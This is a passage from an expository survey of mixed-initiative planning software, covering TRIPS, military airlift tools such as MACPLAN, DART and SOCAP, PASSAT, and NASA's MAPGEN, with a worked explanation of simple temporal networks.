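| 5 | How long will it take? | The program reads the time from the straw plan or the expected scenario | An answer, with the plan unchanged |
| 6 | Take them to Calypso instead | The problem solver changes the objective and the planner finds a new solution | A route ending at Calypso |
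| 7 | First fly them to High Pass junction | The planner adds a particular flight | A flight to the junction |
| 8 | Then take them to Calypso by truck | The planner extends the solution | A road journey after the flight |
| 9 | What if we used buses instead? | The problem solver creates a second whole plan and the planner fills it in | The bus plan |
| 10 | Forget it | The problem solver rejects one of the two plans | The other plan |
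| 11 | Use the bus plan, then | The problem solver makes the bus plan current | The bus plan |
| 12 | The weather has changed, so forget the whole thing | The problem solver deletes the plan and its objective | No evacuation from Exodus |

Turns 3, 6 and 9 all contain the word "instead", but the first two are corrections and the third is a what-if question about buses. A correction changes the current plan, and the manager can get the old version back only by undoing the change. The what-if question leaves the flight and the truck journey unchanged and adds a complete alternative. The problem solver then creates, compares, rejects and selects whole plans without altering their contents, so the manager can ask which option is faster before she commits to either.

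Keeping several plans also creates a new way to misunderstand the manager. At turn 10, "it" could mean the bus plan or the plan with the flight and truck. If she means the bus plan, she has changed her mind one turn after rejecting it, and the program can return to it only if it kept that plan. TRIPS generally treated the manager as still discussing the same plan and objective until she indicated otherwise, for example by asking to go back to the helicopter plan.

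Allen and Ferguson acknowledged that the working prototype fell short of this example. TRIPS had a sound way to keep alternatives apart, but it supported only limited comparisons between them, so it gave the manager less help in choosing. They listed better what-if reasoning as future work.

### Working out what to change

As in TRAINS-96, the problem solver had to identify which operation the manager intended before it changed anything. "Can we use a helicopter to get the people from Abyss" might be a question about what helicopters can do or a suggestion to send one. As a suggestion, it could introduce a new goal, extend an unfinished journey or replace a truck in an existing plan. Unless the wording gave a clue, TRIPS first tried to interpret a request as an extension, then as a modification, and finally as a new goal. It also rejected interpretations that made no sense, such as adding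 a goal already in the plan.

To modify a plan, the problem solver worked out what the old plan must contain, what to delete and what to add. "Send truck one to Abyss instead of Bath" makes sense only if some part of the plan sends truck one to Bath. The problem solver looked for such a part, starting with whatever the manager had discussed last. If Bath was part of the objective, the problem solver changed the objective and found a new solution. If Bath was only a stop on the way to something else, it replaced the actions that took the truck there and left the objective alone.

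The choice of level affects how much the program must replan. If the user asks to replace a truck with a helicopter that carries a different load, swapping the vehicles in the existing solution could produce a plan that doesn't work, so the program has to change the specification of the goal and replan that part. Similarly, "Don't send the truck to Abyss" leaves the people there in need of evacuation, while "Forget about the people at Abyss" removes the goal of evacuating them.

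The program then had to fit the change into the rest of the plan. Allen and Ferguson wanted minimal perturbation, which means making the plan valid again while moving everything else as little as possible. They warned that computing a new best plan at every step could confuse and frustrate the manager. For additions, TRIPS tried three methods in order, which an extra pickup during the evacuation of Abyss can illustrate:

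1. Keep every existing action and its order fixed, and look for a place to insert the pickup.
2. If that fails, rearrange the evacuation of Abyss but keep the rest of the island's plan fixed.
3. If that also fails, reopen the whole plan.

Inserting actions without disturbing the rest of the plan was enough in the vast majority of cases. The method is quick and easy to understand, but it limits disruption only by trying less disruptive changes first. Once the program reopens the whole plan, it has no measure of how much the new plan differs from the old one, and Allen and Ferguson conceded that the difference might be substantial. The prototype also handled only limited types of changes, although these covered most of what people tried.

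One of the main causes of failure was that the manager hadn't stated a goal. Suppose the manager sends a truck to Abyss without mentioning the people there. The program may add the trip without working out its purpose, and then it can't properly interpret a later request to change the trip. This prevented some users from modifying their plans as they wished.

### Acting when the world changes

In early versions of TRIPS, the user and the program took strict turns. A single component, the dialogue manager, interpreted what the user said, controlled the planning and chose the reply. Allen, Ferguson and Stent (2001) explain in *An Architecture For More Realistic Conversational Systems* that the program could therefore take the dialogue initiative to clear up a misunderstanding but couldn't take the task initiative. Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative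 Problem-Solving*, call this kind of design a pipeline. The user's words go in at one end and a reply comes out at the other, so the system typically does nothing until the user speaks.

A pipeline has to deal with one suggestion before moving on to the next, but people planning together don't always do this. The Rochester team recorded pairs of people handling simulated emergencies in Monroe County, New York. In one conversation, a speaker suggests making three trips with a helicopter. Without responding to this, the other proposes immediately sending an ambulance to another location, apparently because that seems more urgent.

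The new design replaced the dialogue manager with three components that run at the same time:

- The Interpretation Manager works out what the user is trying to do and records any obligation to respond.
- The Behavioral Agent decides what the system should do. It considers what the user has said, the system's own continuing goals and obligations, and reports of events in the world.
- The Generation Manager decides what to say or display, and when.

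A fourth component, the Task Manager, connects them to the domain reasoners and to facts about the particular task. For instance, if the user says the bridge over the Genesee River is blocked, the Interpretation Manager queries the Task Manager about whether the current plan uses the bridge. If it does, the user probably wants a new route. If it doesn't, and reopening a bridge is a reasonable goal in this task, the user may be proposing to reopen it.

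Allen and colleagues trace how the design handles the question "Where are the ambulances?" The Task Manager identifies ambulances as resources, so the Interpretation Manager infers that the user wants to know about those available for the plan. The Interpretation Manager records an obligation to answer and passes the request to the Behavioral Agent. Meanwhile the Generation Manager can acknowledge the question before it has an answer. The Behavioral Agent may then find the ambulances, ask which kind the user means, or report that it can't find the answer.

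The system may also set the question aside if something more urgent happens. The Generation Manager can then apologise and promise to return to the ambulances, or issue a time-critical warning immediately. The system keeps a record of the unanswered question and can come back to it.

Because reports from the world go directly to the Behavioral Agent, the system can act when the user has said nothing. If it learns that someone has had a heart attack, it can tell the user and let the user decide what to do. It can also take the task initiative by adopting the goal of getting the patient to hospital and starting to work on a solution.

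The design allows such behaviour, but when it occurs depends on the relative priorities of the system's goals and obligations. Allen and colleagues don't give a rule for setting those priorities, although Horvitz gave one for his calendar program. In August 2000, Allen and colleagues demonstrated a first version on an emergency relief problem, using planning, scheduling and simulation programs from other institutions. They were still extending the Behavioral Agent and the Generation Manager when they described the design.

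### Proposals that both partners must accept

The three components share a general model of how two partners solve a problem, which Allen, Blaylock and Ferguson also developed in a separate paper in 2002. The model has four kinds of object:

- An objective is a goal, such as evacuating Exodus.
- A solution is a proposed way to achieve an objective.
- A resource is something that a solution uses, such as a truck.
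- A situation is the set of circumstances in which a solution would apply. It can be hypothetical, so the partners can consider what they would do if a road closed.

Partners can create, select, evaluate, compare, modify, repair or abandon these objects. Many of these actions need both partners, one to start the action by proposing it and the other to complete it by accepting. In this model, a user who says "use the buses" is proposing a solution, and the buses become part of the shared plan only when the program accepts. A program that only executes commands would treat the same words as an instruction to change the plan. The program's own proposals also need the user's acceptance.

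Ferguson and Allen (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving*, show what this involves with the example of a program that acts as an office assistant. A user says she wants to buy a projector for her class. She might be expressing a wish, in which case "OK" is a suitable reply. She might be saying that she intends to buy it herself, in which case the assistant could wish her luck. Or she might be proposing that they buy it together. The program prefers this last interpretation because its job is to assist. If it accepts, it has its own commitment to getting the projector bought, and must tell her if it finds it can't do its part.

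The commitment then gives the program reasons to speak. To make the purchase, it needs to agree on a budget with the user, so it goes through the following steps:

1. If they already agree on a figure, it does nothing more.
2. If it has committed itself to a figure, it tells the user.
3. If it prefers a figure, it proposes it.
4. If it believes that the user prefers a figure, it checks with her.
5. Otherwise, it asks her.

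If the program asks and she says $1,500, it treats her answer as another proposal, whereas a program that executes commands would enter the number. If its information shows that only $1,000 is available, it should refuse and explain why. The program asks about the budget because it can't go on without an agreed figure, not because Ferguson and Allen wrote a separate rule for when it should take the initiative.

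The 2007 system could refuse a proposed action. It judged the action by checking whether it had a method for that kind of task, so it had few grounds for questioning a request it could carry out. Ferguson and Allen describe a user who requests a projector at nine in the morning and again at five. A good assistant would ask whether she had forgotten the first request, but they said this would take a more sophisticated model than theirs.

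### How well it worked

The Rochester team published little evidence of how well TRIPS worked. In 2002 Allen and Ferguson reported that untrained users had a good chance of producing a useful evacuation plan, but generally finished no faster than they would have with a human partner who had the same information. They didn't report the number of users, completion rate or times. Users may have been about as fast as they would have been with a human partner, which would have been impressive for a speech system of that period, or they may have been much slower. Allen and Ferguson also didn't test whether comparing alternatives led people to better plans. The TRAINS-95 experiment, despite its limits, gives a much clearer picture of what users could do.

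The public demonstrations don't fill the gap. The University of Rochester's *TRIPS Movies* (2000) include a six-and-a-half-minute Pacifica session recorded in real time. Its *TRIPS Command Post of the Future Movie* (2000), from a demonstration for DARPA, the American defence research agency, shows the system supporting a search through alternative courses of action. The team admitted that TRIPS could handle only problems smaller than the huge operation in the rest of the demonstration. A staff member operated TRIPS for the officer in charge, so the recording doesn't show a commander planning with the program directly.

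Allen and Ferguson hoped in 2002 that within five years an untrained person working with the system would solve problems faster and better than two people working together. In their 2007 article, Ferguson and Allen reported no such result and said researchers still had to work out how to evaluate mixed-initiative systems. They preferred to measure performance on whole tasks, because good interpretation can make up for poor speech recognition, and an excellent algorithm is of little use if the system can't communicate its results.

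They were more confident about the design. Separate components running at the same time let either partner take the initiative, and the knowledge that guided the program's own behaviour also helped it interpret the user's. They noted that users often took computing power for granted and cared more about being able to refine a result and examine its details. This agrees with the earlier finding that revision mattered more than planning from scratch.

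Ferguson and Allen had also come to think that an assistant that only makes plans is too limited. Someone has to carry out the plan, and the user and the program may have to repair it together when something goes wrong. Users can also teach the program new ways of doing things. Ferguson and Allen concluded that it was very hard even to build realistic plans with people without considering how those people would use them. Their later systems therefore combined planning with carrying out and learning tasks, and by 2007 they were applying this approach to personal health care, office work and the command of teams of software agents.

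Burstein, Ferguson and Allen also built a prototype for professional planners that combined parts of TRIPS with other planning software. According to the University of Rochester's *The Airlift Domain*, the other software used for military airlift was the CAMPS Mission Planner, one of several experimental scheduling tools that BBN Technologies and the Kestrel Institute had helped to develop.

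## Military airlift and deployment planners

Military airlift planners face much larger problems than the evacuation of Pacifica. When the United States sends forces abroad, its planners work from a list of movement requirements, each a quantity of cargo or a number of passengers that must go from one airfield to another within set dates. In *MACPLAN, a Mixed-Initiative Approach to Airlift Planning*, Kissmeyer and Tallant give the example of 30 tons of cargo and 10 passengers that are ready to load at Airfield A on day 0 and must reach Airfield B between day 1 and day 3. A single operation can involve thousands of such requirements.

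Planners have to meet airlift requirements with a limited number of aircraft. Cargo too big for a pallet needs particular types of aircraft, and the largest items fit only on the C-5, a very large military transport. Aircraft also differ in range, speed and the runways they need. Each airfield can handle only so much cargo and so many passengers a day, and some aircraft or operators can't use it because of parking, runways or politics.

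Requirements that are easy to meet one at a time may be impossible to meet together. Suppose 40 loads of 30 tons each are due at Airfield B between day 1 and day 3, and the airfield can unload 300 tons a day. The loads total 1,200 tons, but the airfield can unload only 900 in three days, so ten loads will be late. The planner could send those ten to another airfield, but their aircraft might then take up parking space that another unit needs.

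Because aircraft break down and airfields close, the plans that Kissmeyer and Tallant describe consist of guidelines and don't specify every flight. A guideline might keep civilian aircraft out of Airfield C, or use three Boeing 747s from one operator for the first nine days and four after that. A simulation then turns the guidelines and the requirements into a detailed schedule. Many schedules can fit one set of guidelines, much as many concrete plans could fit one abstract plan in TRIPS.

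### MACPLAN and the work before the simulation

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, built MACPLAN for the US Air Force in the late 1980s. Until then, airlift planners worked mostly on paper. They read printed reports, plotted airfields on a map, drew routes on charts and typed the result into a simulation on a mainframe computer. The simulation predicted a plan's outcome well, but its reports were cryptic and it didn't check beforehand whether the plan made sense. A planner might wait through a long run only to find that some passengers were due at an airfield where no passenger aircraft could land. Planners usually needed many rounds of changes and simulation, and by the time they became good at the job they were often about to leave for another post.

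The MITRE team kept the simulation and worked on the steps that came before it. They judged that this kind of planning, done before a crisis, didn't need the best plan, so they aimed for a workable one. The planner and the program divided the work as follows.

| What the planner did | What MACPLAN did |
|---|---|
| Loaded the movement requirements | Grouped the airfields by region and drew direct routes between groups |
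| Looked over the routes | Showed in red the legs that were too long for the aircraft in the plan |
| Marked an area of the map for stopovers | Added the suitable airfields in that area |
| Typed a guideline such as "Disallow C-5s at airfield A" | Added the guideline to the plan |
| Asked for a check of the routes | Applied rules taken from expert planners and explained any problem |
| Asked for a trial run | Ran a rough simulation and showed where and when bottlenecks would occur |
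| Sent the plan to the mainframe | Converted it to the format that the full simulation needed |

Grouping the airfields greatly reduced the number of routes. If five airfields in one region send cargo to four in another, there are up to 20 pairs of airfields to connect, but only one pair of groups.

The human planner had the task initiative and could choose which parts of the plan to work out by hand and which to leave to the program. MACPLAN acted unprompted mainly when the planner changed something. Each value in the plan, such as the shortest time between two launches, had constraints that the program checked whenever the value changed. If the new value broke a constraint, the program either explained the violation and let the planner continue, or kept the old value. It didn't rearrange the rest of the plan to accommodate the change, so the planner had to work out what else to adjust.

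After planners evaluated MACPLAN in their normal work for six months, Kissmeyer and Tallant reported that it let planners develop plans "an order of magnitude faster". They gave no timings or number of planners, and worked for the organisation that built it. A large gain is still believable, because the program cut the number of long simulation runs to one or two per plan. Planners often said they would have missed important details without it, though nobody compared the quality of plans made with and without MACPLAN. Much of the benefit probably came from readable displays and early checks, with little of the searching that automated planners do.

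### The ARPA/Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative

In 1989 DARPA (called ARPA for part of the 1990s) and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory began a much larger programme, the ARPA/Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative. Tate's *Smart Planning* (1996) put its funding at about $66 million over three phases, due to run until 1998. The initiative brought researchers from universities, companies and government agencies together with the military staff who would use their programs. It mainly studied how to plan military responses to crises, and for the first three or four years it concentrated on transport.

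BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997) describes the initiative's three tiers. In the first, research groups, most of them at universities such as Rochester, developed methods. In the second, industrial laboratories combined several methods in joint experiments. The third turned the most promising combinations into large demonstrations and prototypes for military users. The initiative's shared test problems included one set on the island of Pacifica.

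Few researchers knew how military transport worked or had realistic data, so two companies, BBN and ISX, collected sample problems, background material and software for everyone to use. They also worked with the researchers on KRSL, a common language that let programs from different laboratories exchange plans. One group's scheduler could then work on a plan that another group's planner had produced.

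Agreeing on what counted as success was harder. In BBN's example, one group was preparing an existing planner for an early demonstration, another was trying to define "cooperation" between programs, and a third was looking for scheduling methods that could handle problems of military size. Cohen, Dean and colleagues (1994) noted in *Handbook of Evaluation for the ARPA/Rome Lab Planning Initiative* that government officials, scientists and users all had their own goals for the programme. The handbook offered methods for measuring progress but left the goals open to discussion.

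The initiative organised four large demonstrations. The first was DART, a tool for transport planners, and the second was SOCAP, which generated plans for whole operations. The third, TARGET, gave groups of planners a shared store of plans, and the fourth was a tool for planning air campaigns.

### DART and the claim that it repaid 30 years of research

DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, let transport planners quickly create, evaluate and change a plan for moving forces. The planners decided what to move and what to alter, and the program estimated whether the available transport could deliver everything on time.

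According to the Wikipedia article *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, BBN and ISX showed officials an early version of the tool in July 1990. The military asked for a prototype that November, and the developers had one working within eight weeks. They delivered it to the US Transportation Command, which manages military transport, as Operation Desert Storm began in 1991.

People often repeat the claim that DART's use in the Gulf repaid everything the US government had spent on artificial intelligence over 30 years. Tate traces the claim to an assessment of the American AI industry that the Department of Commerce published in August 1994. He repeats it but gives no figures for the saving or the spending.

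Supporting such a claim would require an estimate of what the campaign would have cost without DART. That is very difficult to produce for a war that happened once, under great time pressure, with many other changes going on. The claim also depends on when DART arrived. Operation Desert Shield, the build-up of forces, began in August 1990, five months before Desert Storm. If the prototype arrived only as the fighting began, it came too late to affect much of the build-up, although it could still have helped with supplies and with bringing the forces home.

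Even a well-documented saving might not show what planning research was worth. MACPLAN suggests that a good display and some simple checks can save planners a lot of time, and a tool like DART could owe much of its value to such features. The claim about DART's savings is reasonable evidence that officials were very pleased with it, but not that anybody had measured a saving of that size. A military command took up the tool in the middle of a crisis, which is more convincing, since few other research planning systems of that period got that far.

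### SOCAP and the choices left to the user

DART could test a transport plan, but someone first had to decide which forces to send and why. SOCAP, the System for Operations Crisis Action Planning, helped with this earlier stage. SRI International, a research institute in California, built it on SIPE-2, an automated planner that begins with a broad goal and replaces it step by step with more specific actions. Bienkowski (1996), in *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development*, explains that a plan normally went through five levels:

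1. The user chooses a general strategy, such as a show of force or a full defence.
2. The plan gains a goal for each known threat, together with operations to meet the threats, the forces to carry them out and the places where those forces must be.
3. SOCAP adds the actions needed to get the forces to those places.
4. It adds intermediate stops for the airlift where necessary, and works out how long the movements take.
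5. It adds further movements and their durations.

At many points the user chose among several ways to achieve a goal, and could explore different plans for the same crisis by choosing differently. SOCAP checked the constraints and worked out the details. Another program then added the supporting units the chosen forces would need and passed the whole list to DART to check whether the transport was feasible.

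SOCAP also recorded which actions depended on which, and this helped when circumstances changed. If a country withdrew permission for aircraft to fly over it, for example, the user deleted that permission from the list of facts, and SOCAP worked out the effect on the plan. It showed new or altered actions in a different colour so the user could see how far the change had spread. In MACPLAN, by contrast, the user had to work out how to repair the plan.

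In early versions, users couldn't specify the order in which the planner pursued its goals, which might frustrate an officer who wanted to settle the hardest part first. SRI changed SIPE-2 so that users could pick the next goal. SIPE-2 also couldn't reason about time, so the team added Tachyon, a General Electric program that worked out the consequences of time limits at the end of each planning level.

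In early 1992 the initiative demonstrated SOCAP at the Pentagon and at US Central Command in Florida. Bienkowski wrote that this showed the approach was feasible, but not that it was effective in real operations. Some critics thought people don't plan military operations by breaking goals down one level at a time, and that SIPE-2 couldn't express principles such as economy of force. Bienkowski replied that they had overlooked SOCAP's most promising uses, which were preparing complicated input for tools like DART, exploring what-if questions and doing tedious detailed work. That is a sensible defence, though these uses make SOCAP more of an assistant than a planner of operations.

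### An officer's objection to the black box

In 1994 SRI connected SOCAP to the initiative's tool for planning air campaigns. More than half the effort in such planning went into turning broad objectives into specific tasks, and SRI hoped that SOCAP could take over much of that work. In this experiment SOCAP ran automatically and presented the user with finished alternatives.

The existing tool treated the objectives as independent, but SIPE-2 made a single plan for all of them and tracked how the tasks depended on each other. SRI therefore had to write complicated code to split SIPE-2's plans into separate options and join the user's selections into one valid plan. If the user chose nothing for an objective, the program took the tasks from a default plan. If a new choice conflicted with what an earlier one required, the program ignored the new choice and displayed a warning.

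In one test, SIPE-2 received eight objectives and found three plans for them. The testers then picked one option from each plan, and SIPE-2 had to build a fourth plan from parts of the others. The warnings were useful, but when choices conflicted, the program gave priority to the one the user had made first. A user who cared more about the later choice would have to go back and change the earlier one.

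In March 1995 the team showed the combined system to two officers from Checkmate, a group that used the air campaign tool. One of them, Colonel Bob Plebanek, found the planner's actions hard to follow and was uncomfortable about giving up control to a "black box". He liked a display of the links between tasks, but he also wanted to know what criteria the program used to make its choices and to see the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

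This was one officer's reaction to a demonstration, but it was specific. The list of tasks showed him the result without showing how the program had weighed the options. The SRI team thought officers would accept an automatic planner if it explained its decisions in military terms and let them override the ones they disliked. The team decided to work on explanations before adding more knowledge about air campaigns.

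Researchers at the University of Edinburgh addressed another aspect of plan visibility in their planner, O-Plan. *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2* points out that people with different roles may want to see the same plan in different forms. A technical planner may want a Gantt chart, which shows activities as bars along a timeline, while someone else may understand a map or an animation better. O-Plan had a standard connection for outside display programs, so a group could add a new view without changing the planner. Such views can present a plan in familiar terms, but they don't give the reasons Plebanek wanted for the program's choices. O-Plan's own facilities for joint planning remained fairly basic. In *O-Plan Mixed Initiative Planning Capabilities and Protocols*, Drabble and Tate presented them as simple interfaces within a framework for experiments.

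### Steering a plan around trouble

A sound transport plan can still go wrong once ships and aircraft start to move. Oates and Cohen (1994) studied what they called plan steering, in which a program monitors a plan as it is carried out, predicts problems and changes the plan to avoid them. In their experiments, the program managed the schedule of a simulated shipping network.

Predicting delays can help planners prevent them. Suppose a port can unload four ships a day, but six will arrive on each of the next five days. The queue will grow by two ships a day, reaching ten by the end of the fifth day. A program that compares expected arrivals with the port's capacity can flag the problem on the first morning and suggest sending two ships a day to a neighbouring port, so that no queue forms. Someone who reacts only to a visible queue may not act until the end of the third day, when six ships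 are already waiting. But if the prediction is wrong and two of the ships were going to be late anyway, diverting them wastes time.

Oates and Cohen's program used only simple rules and limited knowledge of shipping, but it significantly increased the amount of cargo that got through. In later experiments, people and the program working together did better than either did alone.

The TRAINS-95 experiment had no such comparison, so the steering result is some of the better evidence from this period that a person and a program can plan better together than separately. Perhaps the program could monitor every port at once while the person was better at deciding which warnings to act on. But the experiments were simulated, and the program had access to the position of every ship. Reports from a real operation are often late or wrong, which would make both prediction and steering harder.

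### Reusing plans that people have made

Military planners usually find an earlier operation that resembles the new one and adapt its plan. A program called ForMAT supported this by storing plans that people had built, letting them search the collection and helping them analyse what a plan would do. Veloso and Mulvehill connected it to Prodigy/Analogy, an automated planner that could also reuse old plans.

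Both programs worked with past plans, but they needed different information. A planner's records may contain little more than a list of units, destinations and dates, though an experienced person can often guess why each item is there. Prodigy/Analogy adapted an old plan by using the reasons for its steps, so it needed a record of which goal each step served and what conditions made it necessary.

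Suppose an old plan sent a field hospital to a town with no electricity, along with a generator to power the hospital. The record lists both but not why the generator was needed. In a new crisis, the planner copies the list for a town with a reliable power supply. A program can't tell from the list whether the new operation needs the generator. If the record included the reason, the program could suggest leaving the generator behind and using the space on the aircraft for something else.

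The solution was to have ForMAT users state their objectives and link them. In the example, the user would record that the generator powers the hospital and that the hospital treats casualties. ForMAT and Prodigy/Analogy exchanged messages while the user worked, so Prodigy/Analogy could respond to new objectives with suggestions based on earlier plans, which the user could accept or refuse. A user who expected attacks on the town's power lines would keep the generator, and the program wouldn't need any information about the threat.

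Such a system depends on users recording their objectives. TRIPS had a similar difficulty when managers sent trucks somewhere without saying why. In ForMAT, the person who records the reasons may not benefit from them, because they are most useful when someone else reuses the plan months or years later. A busy planner in a crisis might well skip the extra step.

### Advice and incomplete outlines

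Karen Myers, a researcher at SRI, wanted to let users influence a planner without specifying every step. In *Advisable Planning Systems*, Myers (1996) proposed letting users guide the planner's search with advice about what the solution should be like or how to find it. For example, a commander might ask for a plan that relies mostly on ships and leave the planner to choose the ships and ports.

Myers and her colleagues later made advice part of PASSAT, a program for writing plans. They intended it mainly for special forces operations, but presented it at a NASA workshop because it might also be used to plan space missions (Myers, Tyson and colleagues, 2002, *PASSAT*). PASSAT came with a library of templates, each describing how to carry out a task by dividing it into smaller ones. A template might contain a standard procedure or a plan from an earlier operation.

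*Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, by Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, describes a planning program whose templates are suggestions that the user can depart from. For each task, the user can apply a template, break the task into smaller ones by hand, sketch a solution or drop the task. When the plan needs a particular place or unit, the program lists the options that satisfy every constraint, but the user can pick something else. An automatic mode can fill in the remaining tasks. PASSAT keeps an agenda of decisions still to make and constraints it hasn't been able to confirm, so that the user doesn't lose track of them in a large plan.

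A sketch is an outline with some tasks missing or only partly specified, and it can mix broad tasks with very detailed ones. PASSAT searches for ways to complete the sketch with its templates, and the user chooses one completion to continue with. These completions settle only what the sketch requires and leave other decisions open, which is closer to the old strategy of least commitment than to the early, complete drafts of TRAINS-95.

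In earlier work on sketching, the program could handle an outline only if the templates allowed at least one valid completion. People's first outlines often contain mistakes, as Ferguson and Allen had also found when they designed plans as arguments. *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching* (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, 2003) therefore extended the method to outlines with no valid completion. The program finds the problems and suggests repairs, and the user decides which to make.

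A hostage rescue shows how sketches and advice work together. One piece of advice in Myers and colleagues' description of PASSAT is to use no more than three landing zones. The rest of this example is invented:

1. The user sketches a plan in which helicopters land a team at three zones, the team frees the hostages, and the helicopters fly everyone to a ship.
2. PASSAT finds no valid way to complete the sketch, because the ship is out of range for the chosen helicopters.
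3. It suggests using a different helicopter or adding a stop to refuel.
4. The user chooses the stop, which adds a fourth landing zone.
5. PASSAT warns that the plan now goes against the advice, and puts the problem on the agenda.
6. The user decides that the limit matters less than getting the hostages out, and drops it.

PASSAT treats advice as a preference the user can give up. Users can also tell it to ignore an ordinary constraint. Myers and colleagues explain that the user may have more recent information, may know the rule is too strict for the situation, or may want to see what would happen without it. Kirkpatrick and his co-authors let an operator add a missing constraint, and PASSAT also lets the user remove a mistaken one.

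Because users can override PASSAT, a plan can go ahead even if the user is wrong about the fuel or the range, although the program records the problem. When the user changes a value, PASSAT rechecks the constraints that the change affects but leaves the user to decide how to fix any that fail. Leaving repairs to the user suits a plan that a few people build over several hours, but it would be tedious if moving one activity by ten minutes upset the times of 30 others.

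Myers and colleagues described how PASSAT worked but did not report a trial comparing it with ordinary planning. A later experiment by Kim, Banks and Shah supported the idea of advice. They asked people for high-level strategies for solving planning problems and gave these to an automated planner as preferences it could break if necessary. The strategies significantly improved the plans without adding much computing time. The experiment tested only guidance given before the planner began its search, whereas PASSAT's users could also change the plan as it developed.

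## How MAPGEN handled a user's edits to a rover's plan

In a Mars rover's daily plan, moving one activity can disrupt the timing of many others. NASA landed two solar-powered rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on opposite sides of Mars in January 2004. According to *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009), a signal took between 6 and 44 minutes to reach a rover and return, so staff on Earth could not steer the rovers in real time. Instead, they sent each rover a full set of instructions for the coming sol, or Martian day, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes.

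The Tactical Activity Planner, here called the user, was responsible for one rover's activity plan for the next sol. The user worked with MAPGEN, the Mixed-initiative Activity Plan GENerator, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). When the user moved an activity, MAPGEN calculated what else had to move.

### More requests than a sol could hold

In *Activity Planning for the Mars Exploration Rovers*, Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues (2004) describe the daily task as getting as much science as possible from a set of requests that the rover couldn't fulfil in full. The scientists had only rough guidance on energy and other resources when they chose their observations. The mission encouraged them to ask for too much, because otherwise the plan might have left part of the sol unused.

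One request could add many activities to the plan. Before taking a picture, for example, the rover had to switch on the camera and warm it up, and its computer had to be running. The computer used too much power to be left on all the time, so staff also had to plan when it would be on. After MAPGEN had broken down the requests, a plan contained from hundreds to the low thousands of activities.

Flight rules, which specify how to operate the rover safely, excluded many combinations of activities, such as moving the arm while driving. Scientific requirements added further limits. *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences* (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006) gives the example of a picture that documents where the arm has been placed. The rover has to wait at least two minutes for vibrations to die down before taking the picture, but must take it before the arm moves again. If the user delays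 the arm work by ten minutes, the picture, the camera's warm-up and the computer's waking time may all have to shift too.

Staff on Earth were also short of time. During the original mission, they had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose objectives, build the plan, and write and check the commands.

### Joining an editor to a planner

The mission required MAPGEN's developers to build on APGEN, a plan editor that JPL had already used for several spacecraft. APGEN gave each activity a fixed time, simulated the plan to calculate its use of energy and other resources, and highlighted broken flight rules. The user then corrected the plan by hand (Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, 2003, *MAPGEN Planner*). Maldague, Page and Chase describe a mode in which APGEN created a plan within the resource limits by itself. But APGEN couldn't record that one activity must start within ten minutes of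 another, or use the problems it found to help repair the plan.

Ames supplied the missing part, a planner called EUROPA. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, gives the example of a camera heater that has to be on for 25 minutes. APGEN would store a heater activity from 8:00 to 8:25. EUROPA stored the start, end and duration as variables linked by constraints. If nothing fixed the exact start, EUROPA could record that the heater comes on between, say, 7:50 and 8:20 and goes off 25 minutes later. A plan that stores ranges like this is called a flexible plan, and it represents many schedules with fixed times.

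APGEN and EUROPA kept separate databases, which MAPGEN synchronised, and a change could begin in either. The user edited the plan on APGEN's screen while EUROPA worked out the consequences. Ai-Chang and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. In APGEN alone, the user could move the picture to 11:00 and receive a warning later. With EUROPA connected, the picture stopped at the end of its permitted range as the user dragged it. The rule had become an active constraint, which the program enforces while the user edits.

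Because EUROPA's ranges covered timing but APGEN calculated energy use for the particular times on the screen, a plan could satisfy every constraint on timing and still use too much energy. The 2003 design included a search that tried small changes to such a plan and kept those that helped. Five years into the mission, according to Barrett and colleagues' description of the routine, users mostly solved the problem by deleting or shortening observations.

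### How a simple temporal network works

EUROPA kept track of the permitted times with a simple temporal network, which Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991) analysed in *Temporal constraint networks*. The network consists of time points, such as the start or end of an activity, and limits on the distances between them. If *X* and *Y* are two time points, a constraint has the form

*a* ≤ *Y* − *X* ≤ *b*,

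where *a* is the minimum distance from *X* to *Y* and *b* is the maximum. If *X* is the start of a 15-minute activity and *Y* is its end, both *a* and *b* are 15. If one picture must start between 30 minutes and six hours after another, *a* is 30 and *b* is 360. Clock times fit the same form, as distances from a fixed reference point.

Suppose scientists want three pictures of the sky, *A*, *B* and *C*, in that order. Each must start at least 30 minutes after the one before, and all must start between 10:00 and 11:30. *A* can't start before 10:00, so *B* can't start before 10:30 and *C* can't start before 11:00. Working backwards, *C* must start by 11:30, so *B* must start by 11:00 and *A* by 10:30. Passing limits from one time point to the next in this way is called propagation.

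| Picture | Range when considered alone | Range after propagation | Range after the user puts *B* at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0–90 | 0–30 | 0–10 |
| *B* | 0–90 | 30–60 | 40 |
| *C* | 0–90 | 60–90 | 70–90 |

Dechter and colleagues proved that each time within a fully propagated range belongs to at least one complete schedule. They also proved that a program can fix the time points one by one, in any order, without reaching a dead end, as long as it chooses each time from the current range and propagates before choosing the next. In an editor, the user can therefore put an activity anywhere in its range, and the program can always adjust the rest.

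The general method turns each constraint into two upper limits:

*Y* − *X* ≤ *b* and *X* − *Y* ≤ −*a*.

Each time point becomes a dot in a diagram. The first limit becomes an arrow of length *b* from *X* to *Y*, and the second an arrow of length −*a* from *Y* back to *X*. Following several arrows adds their limits together, so the shortest path between two points gives the tightest limit on the time between them. In the example, the path from 10:00 to *C* has length 90, and the arrows from *C* to *B* and from *B* to *A* each have length −30. The total is 30, which is the latest start for *A*, measured from 10:00.

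Suppose someone shortens the window so that it ends at 10:50. The same path now has length 50 − 30 − 30 = −10, so *A* must start by 9:50. But *A* can't start before 10:00, which gives an arrow of length 0 from *A* back to the reference point. This arrow and the path form a loop of length −10. Since the loop ends where it began, adding up its limits gives 0 ≤ −10, which is impossible. A loop like this is called a negative cycle, and a network that contains one has no valid schedule.

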